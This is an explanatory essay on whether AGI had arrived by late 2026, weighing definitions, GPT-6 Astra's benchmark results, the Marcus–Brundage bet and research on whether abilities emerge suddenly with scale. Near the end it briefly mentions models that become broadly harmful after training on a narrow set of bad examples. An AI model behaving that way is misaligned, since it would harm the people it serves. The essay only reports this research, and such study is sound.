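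Much of their article is about what general intelligence does not require. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California San Diego, a generally intelligent system can make mistakes and have gaps in its knowledge, since every person does. It can work quite differently from a human brain. It also doesn't have to surpass people, which would make it superintelligent. The comparison is always with an individual person, which makes the standard much easier to meet. If AGI had to match the experts in every field, including medicine, law and number theory, almost every human would fail too.

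Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a test that other San Diego researchers reported in March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
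- The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve.

They judge that the best models had already reached the first two tiers.

The step from this evidence to the conclusion relies on how we judge each other. We talk to people and watch them solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and we infer that they are intelligent because that best explains what we see. Chen and colleagues want us to hold machines to the same standard. Philosophers call this reasoning "inference to the best explanation". Doctors use it when they diagnose measles from a rash and a fever.

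### Is behaviour good enough evidence?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says we must also consider everything else we know. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper knew that a nearby factory made convincing imitations. Similarly, Maudlin thinks it is relevant that engineers built language models and that nobody brought them up or sent them to school.

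Maudlin also gives the example of a giant look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible message. The table would pass any typed test without being intelligent. This is a good objection to defining intelligence as behaviour, but a weaker objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour, because the best explanation of the behaviour has to be physically possible. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^200 possible 50-word messages, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. No language model can be such a table, so something else must explain how it answers questions that nobody has asked before. Maudlin replies that the table's size is irrelevant, and that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being impossibly large. But this second point assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the claim in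 dispute.

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a later reply in *Nature*, raises a related objection that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as equal black boxes and compare only their outputs. Vannacci calls this symmetry fictitious. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation for what people do. But engineers designed language models to predict the next piece of text, and in Vannacci's view this explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence. Establishing AGI would therefore require finding behaviour that this mechanism couldn't fully explain.

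No machine could pass that test, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. The same is presumably true of brains, and an exact explanation of how the brain produces speech wouldn't show that people were never intelligent. "It predicts the next word" describes what developers trained the model to do, but doesn't explain what happens inside the model when it does this well. Leon Bergen, one of the four academics, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how these abilities came about. Vannacci is right that the two cases differ, but that is a reason to ask for more evidence from machines, not to conclude that no amount would be enough.

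These objections also matter less to whether a system is AGI than to whether it is intelligent. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI only by what a system can do. An impossibly large look-up table would meet that definition if it did most people's jobs better than they could, even if it understood nothing.

### Bodies, goals and learning

Chen and colleagues also reply to critics who think that language models lack something essential. Some of these replies are better than others.

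Their best reply to the objection that general intelligence requires a body is that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only from radio messages, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that Hawking still had a body and acted on his own goals, and that an intelligent alien might not be *generally* intelligent. Daniel Story points out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes moving around, yet dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. The simplest solution is to limit the definition to non-physical tasks, as Google DeepMind's levels do. The conclusion then holds, but only for a narrower kind of AGI.

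Chen and colleagues admit that language models don't set their own goals and usually act only when a user asks them to. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only ever answered questions. Conner replies that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations, and that one analogy isn't enough to show otherwise. Either way, OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous, so a system that only answered questions wouldn't qualify.

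Their reply about learning is weaker. Language models need far more examples than children do, but according to Chen and colleagues, a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That works if intelligence is a matter of performance, but it doesn't answer François Chollet, who defines intelligence so that the faster learner is more intelligent. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a human and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better.

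Finally, language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods with complete confidence. Chen and colleagues point out that people can be just as confident about false memories. One commenter on Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which subjects they are likely to get wrong, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. Since people are generally intelligent despite their mistakes, it is more important to compare how often people and models make mistakes, and whether users can tell when to check.

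The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another. It also criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people associate with superintelligence and the singularity. Chen and colleagues do distinguish AGI from superintelligence, but a reader who sees only that "AGI is here" may miss the distinction.

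### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had originally expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about what people will say, so a survey could test it without anyone examining a model.

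Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI on X, writing "AGI has arrived" (PYMNTS, *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*). He also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Kahn 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), so by his own earlier account AGI did not arrive with Astra in September. His evidence in March was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026), which suspects that he is just trying to sell more chips.

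Huang's commercial interest doesn't make his claim false, but nobody can check it without a definition of AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

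A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, tried to supply the missing tests. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's published results with tests researchers have proposed over the decades, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, and the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It finds no generally accepted test for AGI, and no direct results for Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed measuring. For the imitation game, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

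### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Some of the most impressive evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. Like the earlier puzzles, the games require only very basic knowledge.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores depend on how many actions an AI needs compared with this baseline, so a system that wins only after many unnecessary actions scores badly. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*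 (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves.

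In July, OpenAI had looked into why its models did so badly at these games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves company-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons between models fair.

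ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Memory made much more difference to Astra's results than extra reasoning did. Under the standard harness, where Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort allowed. With an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including "none".

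The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. But ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and Astra didn't.

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It called the result a major milestone, but it had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and repeated this in September. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation, unlike most of real life. ARC Prize also defines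 AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games test only a few skills.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures adaptability and leaves out many other parts of intelligence. He offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Brockman, Walsh and ARC Prize disagree about how much else a system must do, beyond scoring 99.9% as Astra did, to count as AGI.

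### Astra's weaker results

Astra did much less well on some other benchmarks. This selection comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which compares it with OpenAI's previous model and a rival from Anthropic:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | Not given |
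| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions | 57.2% | Not given | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

The table gives no human score for AutomationBench, so we can't tell whether Astra, at 41.4%, is better or worse than office workers. A low score can still be human-level, since the average person got less than half marks on ARC-AGI-3 and most people would get close to zero on FrontierMath. The score does show that Astra is far from reliable at these tasks, which matters for any definition of AGI that requires a system to work without supervision.

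The table is also a problem for the claim that AGI arrived with Astra in particular. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of it on Humanity's Last Exam and close behind on programming. If Astra's general ability made it AGI, there is presumably a good case that Claude Fable 5.1 was AGI too.

### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Marcus prefers a test that he agreed on well before Astra. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe them, four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. In the order they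 list them, the tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
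6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions.
7. Write Pulitzer-standard books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-standard screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. A panel of judges will decide the result.

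Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but falling short of eight would not be strong evidence against it. Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so to pass, a system has to do at least two of the hardest four, which almost no human could do. Forrester reasonably objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Brundage would lose the bet if a system managed only the first six tasks, but that system would be more versatile than most people.

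Some evidence is already encouraging for Brundage. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after the model's training data ended. The fourth task requires this kind of ability, though one game is far from "almost any". The judges will also find some tasks much easier to mark than others, since a computer can check a formal proof but people will disagree about whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

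### Which system are we judging?

Within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. This would be some of the best evidence yet for revolutionary discovery, the third tier of Chen and colleagues, if Astra had found the proof. According to the AGI Society, a more capable internal OpenAI model produced it, and Astra only helped formalize and verify it. The society warns that abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them.

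Almost any collection of narrow programs would look general if we counted them as one system. A chess engine, a translator and a protein-folding program can do a lot between them, but none of them can take on a new kind of task. Marcus and Brundage therefore rule out ten completely separate systems, but allow some tailoring to each task at a reasonable cost, with a guideline of about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

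Judging a model entirely by itself would be too strict, though. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning, and customers also use models with software of this kind. In another test by ARC Prize, Astra could run its own code and wrote small programs for each game, including a maze-solver to which it later added rules for combat. It seems reasonable to give a system credit for tools that it builds itself or that come with it as standard, but less reasonable to give Astra credit for a proof that a different model found. The Navier–Stokes result is evidence about what OpenAI could do in September 2026, and anyone who claims that "OpenAI has AGI" can cite it, but Huang's claim was about Astra.

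### Which definitions did Astra meet?

In September 2026, Astra clearly met only the least demanding definitions of AGI. The evidence for most of the others is incomplete, and two can't be tested on Astra.

| Definition | Did Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General as opposed to narrow | Yes | Users can ask it about almost anything |
| Chen and colleagues' standard | Yes, if behaviour is good enough evidence | They thought that earlier models had already met it |
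| Google DeepMind's "Emerging AGI" | Yes | Models of around 2024 had already reached this level |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Unclear | The answer depends on which tasks are on the list |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | The benchmarks cover a small part of paid work and mostly lack human scores |
| Nilsson's employment test | No | Astra has no body, and the test includes manual jobs |
| ARC Prize's definition | Not shown | Astra learned unfamiliar games efficiently, but the definition covers every human skill |
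| Legg's Minimal AGI | Not shown | Astra would have to manage the full range of ordinary cognitive tasks |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Undecided | The deadline is the end of 2027, and judges will decide |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | Can't be tested | Astra's training data already includes general relativity |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Can't be tested | Nobody can compute the score, and the definition sets no threshold |

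Earlier models had met all three of the definitions that Astra clearly met. So although Astra was a large advance, by each of these definitions AGI arrived before Astra was released.

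## Do new capabilities appear suddenly as models grow?

The argument for a singularity depends on new capabilities emerging as AI systems grow. Nobody disputes that new capabilities have appeared, because the largest models can now do many things that no model could do in 2020. The dispute is about whether capabilities arrive suddenly and without warning. If they usually do, it is more plausible that general intelligence would too.

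### Four meanings of "emergent"

In the oldest sense of the word, an emergent property is one that a whole has but its parts lack. In a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of particles have new properties that nobody can work out by simply extrapolating from a few particles. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the example of gold, which is shiny although a single gold atom is not. McKenzie treats this novelty as the defining feature of emergence, and adds that nobody has established whether emergent properties must also be sudden or unpredictable. A traffic jam, for example, is a property of many cars rather than any single car, but it can build up gradually and at predictable times.

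In discussions of AI, people also call an ability emergent for other reasons:

- It rises suddenly, so that small models do no better than guessing and somewhat larger ones do much better.
- Nobody predicted it from the results of smaller models.
- Nobody trained the model to have it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, note that many people use "emergent" for anything a model picks up as a by-product of learning to predict the next word.

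These reasons don't have to go together. Water boils suddenly, for example, but we can predict when it will. Only suddenness and unpredictability have much to do with whether AGI would arrive in a sharp transition. Agüera y Arcas based his case for AGI on abilities that models weren't trained for, and those could have improved slowly and predictably.

The best-known by-product of this kind is in-context learning, where a model works out a new task from a few examples in the user's message, without changing its parameters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the view that many supposedly emergent abilities are just in-context learning. Even if this view is right, we would still need to know how quickly in-context learning improves as models grow.

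### The original evidence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They mostly used published results for families of language models, each with one design in several sizes. They plotted the models' scores against the computation used in training and looked for tasks on which scores stayed near chance up to some critical size, then rose well above chance.

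The most famous case is three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%.

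Some techniques also worked only on models above a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, didn't beat ordinary prompting until models had roughly 100 billion parameters. In one experiment, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks.

Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* later listed every example found by then. Of the 137, 67 are tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that many researchers contributed, and 51 are MMLU subjects. Most of the rest are prompting techniques. Every MMLU subject uses the same multiple-choice format, so a model that already had some of the knowledge could seem to gain dozens of abilities at once by mastering the format.

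Many abilities didn't emerge in this sense. Two of the authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, because there is no exact line between "near-random" and better. They judged that 67 were emergent and that performance had improved smoothly on 58. No model did better than chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 didn't fit any of these groups.

The paper left open whether larger models would gain more abilities, but Wei predicted in his post that they would. Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, support this prediction. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance in one version of the test, and its developers suggested that a different design might be needed. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without such a redesign. The 45 tasks that every model failed in 2022 include sudoku and the original ARC puzzles.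 GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that Wei was right to expect more abilities, although Astra differs from the models of 2022 in much more than size.

Even in 2022, model size wasn't the only cause of new abilities. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA did not, though both had more than twice as many parameters. Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, outscored the largest GPT-3 on MMLU because it had more and better training data. A threshold for an ability, such as 175 billion parameters, therefore applies to only one family of models.

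Some readers immediately saw that these results might matter for the singularity. One had argued against the idea that AI will suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence. In a LessWrong post named after the paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, this reader called the paper "strong evidence" that language models often make surprising jumps, though not enough to resolve the debate.

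### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Scores on particular tasks jump about as language models grow, but *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, improves very predictably. If the model gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of p, its loss on that token is −log p, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. Average loss falls along a smooth curve, and researchers have followed such curves across more than seven orders of magnitude. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

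In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Their argument has four steps:

1. As models grow, their loss on each token falls smoothly.
2. The probability p of getting each token right therefore rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has five tokens, and the model gets each one right independently, it earns the point with probability p^5.
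4. As p rises steadily, p^5 stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The average number of wrong tokens falls by one with each row from the first to the fifth, but someone who looked only at the middle column would think that the ability had appeared between the third and fourth rows. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that a model's errors aren't independent, but find that treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

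The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's progress in addition look less dramatic. If we treat the answers as three digits long, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. That is still fast progress, but the first improvement came with roughly twice as many parameters and the second with 13 times as many. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, none between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could see what happened in between.

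Small tests can make a jump look even sharper. A model that gets each token right 30% of the time will get a five-token answer entirely right about once in 400 questions. On a 100-question test, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, so it would probably seem to have no ability.

On a multiple-choice test, a model gets the point for a question if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option. With two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score for the question from 0 to 1. The average score jumps only if this happens on many questions at about the same model size. If it happens on different questions at different sizes, the average rises gradually.

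### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, the abilities seemed to emerge suddenly as the models grew. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

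For BIG-Bench, they had to work with published scores. Only 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In Wei's hand-sorted data, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match. This fits their explanation, but the figure would mean more if we knew what share of all tasks used those two metrics. They add that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few apparent jumps could be due to chance.

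Their experiments with image models are the most direct test, because the researchers deliberately tried to create a jump. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a suitable cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They produced a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

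These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that every reported jump arose this way. The paper says it doesn't rule out emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, where he attributed the mirage entirely to "the programmers' choice of metric".

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They checked six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But when they rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, are very sensitive to small changes in the error rate.

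### When partial credit is worthless

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think this work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One reply is that partial credit is often useless in practice. If an assistant gets nine of the ten digits of a bank account number right, the money still goes to the wrong place. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* likewise argues that the right metric depends on what it means to master a task, not only on the metric's mathematical form. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences.

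Smooth progress in a model can have sudden economic consequences. A company can't use a bookkeeping model that gets half the digits right, but might quickly adopt one that gets 99.9% right. That change needn't be a surprise, because someone tracking the model's error rate could have seen it coming.

### Thresholds of loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues present stronger evidence that emergence is real. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests regardless of size, so a small model with a lot of training could roughly match a larger one.

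On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb.

Du and colleagues repeated the two exams with continuous metrics, including the probability that a model gives to the correct option, and found the same threshold. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so a lower score is better. The Brier score improved even before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict. But Du and colleagues warn that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model has become better at the task.

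Suppose a model picks one of four answers at random and gives it a probability of 100%. Its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each answer a probability of 25% scores 0.75, which is twice as good, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer. Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger models tend to give less extreme probabilities. This may partly explain why LaMDA's jumps on BIG-Bench disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, a result they treat as support for their view.

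The results from Du and colleagues are hard to explain as an effect of scoring, but scores stayed flat until the threshold and then rose gradually rather than jumping. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of different sizes likewise gained a given recall skill at about the same loss, but closely related skills had different thresholds.

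### The luck of the training run

Large models are so expensive to train that developers rarely train more than one of each size. The result partly depends on the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times to investigate how much the seed matters.

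In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained models of each size from 200 different random seeds. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose fairly gradually as the models grew.

If 20% of small models, 50% of medium ones and 80% of large ones learned a skill, a researcher who trained one of each could easily get two failures followed by a success, and report that the skill emerges in large models. With different random seeds, the researcher might conclude that it emerges in medium ones. The jump in any one series of models is real, because each model either has the skill or lacks it, but the probability of learning it changes smoothly with size.

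Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters on MMLU. They took a model with 500 million parameters, reset its last layers to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some of the models scored close to 0%, which is worse than guessing, because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The rest scored 25% or more. When they used a model three times as large, it learned the format in nearly every run. This supports the suspicion that many entries on Wei's list reflect one skill.

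The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of right and wrong answers, so changing the metric doesn't always remove a jump. They also found that addition requires a minimum model size, since models with only one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide that layer was. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. These results come from small or partly reset models. Nobody can afford to train a leading model 200 times, so we don't know whether its capabilities depend as much on luck.

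### Sudden changes inside a model

Some changes during training are abrupt. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples, such as simple sums, but fails on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new examples rises quickly from chance to near perfect. Language models change similarly when they form *induction heads*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that these components form within a short period of training, during which in-context learning improves sharply.

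*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jumped at the same time as small models were trained, including the length of the words the models produced and the range of their vocabulary. It interprets the jumps as a real internal reorganisation, since none of the measures used a pass mark.

But all these changes happen while a single model trains, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. A sudden change during training doesn't imply a sudden difference between sizes. If every model above a tiny size forms induction heads early in training, a chart of finished models above that size will show no jump.

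Sudden internal changes are also compatible with a smooth fall in loss. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting text consists of many small skills, and that larger networks have room to learn more of them. A network may learn each skill abruptly while its average performance over thousands of skills improves smoothly. But a task that requires five particular skills becomes possible only when the network has learned the last of them. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a very interesting hypothesis, and it would explain how both sides could be right.

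### Predicting what will emerge

How predictable a jump is depends on what forecasters know and measure. Wei and colleagues couldn't predict when an ability would appear, even though they saw loss improve beforehand. Researchers have since developed several forecasting methods, and Berti and colleagues survey some of them.

One method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a task repeatedly until it succeeds. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary test would almost certainly record zero, but repeated attempts can show the rate rising to one in 1,000 and then one in 100 as models grow. Other methods predict a model's loss from the amount of computation, then its score from its loss. These work best once some model has crossed the threshold. Before any of Du and colleagues' models reached a loss of 2.2, no one could have told from their flat MMLU scores where the rise would begin.

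Another way to get early warning is to train a small model directly on the task. Zhao and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that abilities appear in smaller models after this kind of training. The smaller models may have been able to learn the task but had few examples of it in their ordinary training text.

Forecasters would also be less surprised by a sudden rise in an average score if they tracked easy and hard questions separately. Berti and colleagues describe research in which scores on the two groups moved in opposite directions as models grew, so the overall score seemed not to change. If half of the questions go from 25% to 35% and the other half from 25% to 15%, the average stays at 25%. When the second half starts to recover, the average suddenly rises.

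None of these methods covers abilities that nobody has thought to test, because a forecaster needs measured success rates on a task to extrapolate from. Ganguli and colleagues point out that users can ask a language model about anything, so even its developers may not know everything it can do.

### Reasoning models and agents

Charts of ability against size are less informative about the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 than about earlier ones. Reasoning models receive extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and they can use more computation on a hard question. Two models of the same size may therefore have very different abilities, and the same model may do much better when it uses more computation.

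An agent's performance can also jump without any change to the underlying model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, which manages the model's memory and gives it tools. OpenAI almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing the harness. A forecaster who had studied only the model's size and training would not have predicted this gain.

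The same arithmetic as p^5 applies to long tasks. If an agent has to complete 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish the task without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. A seemingly small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which makes them more reliable than in this calculation and harder to predict.

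Researchers also call some behaviour emergent without meaning that it appears suddenly as models grow. Berti and colleagues describe groups of agents that develop shared conventions without being told to, and models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The conventions are emergent in Anderson's sense, because they belong to the group and not to any one agent. The harmful behaviour is a by-product that nobody trained for directly. Both are good reasons to test AI systems carefully, but they aren't evidence that general intelligence will appear all at once.

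### The model, the metric or the forecaster?

A reported jump can come from the model itself, the metric, or gaps in what forecasters know. GPT-3's sudden improvement at addition was largely due to the metric, which ignored partly correct answers, and to the lack of models between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The loss thresholds and the clusters of training runs show that some changes in models remain whichever metric is used. But improvement after the thresholds is gradual, and the clusters reflect a probability that rises smoothly. Particular skills therefore do go through real transitions, but people who see only a few models and pass-or-fail scores will tend to overestimate how sudden these are.

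For AGI to arrive as a sharp transition in this way, many capabilities would have to appear at about the same time. Wei and colleagues' own results suggest that they don't. Among the tasks in their summary table that models could do from a few examples, the most demanding required about 190 times as much training computation as the least demanding. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues found, covering that range takes almost four years.

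The best evidence on the other side is that four of Du and colleagues' tests had the same threshold. But those tests cover only exams and mathematical word problems, and models that had passed the threshold still needed a good deal more training to raise their scores.

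## How can uneven abilities be combined into one verdict?

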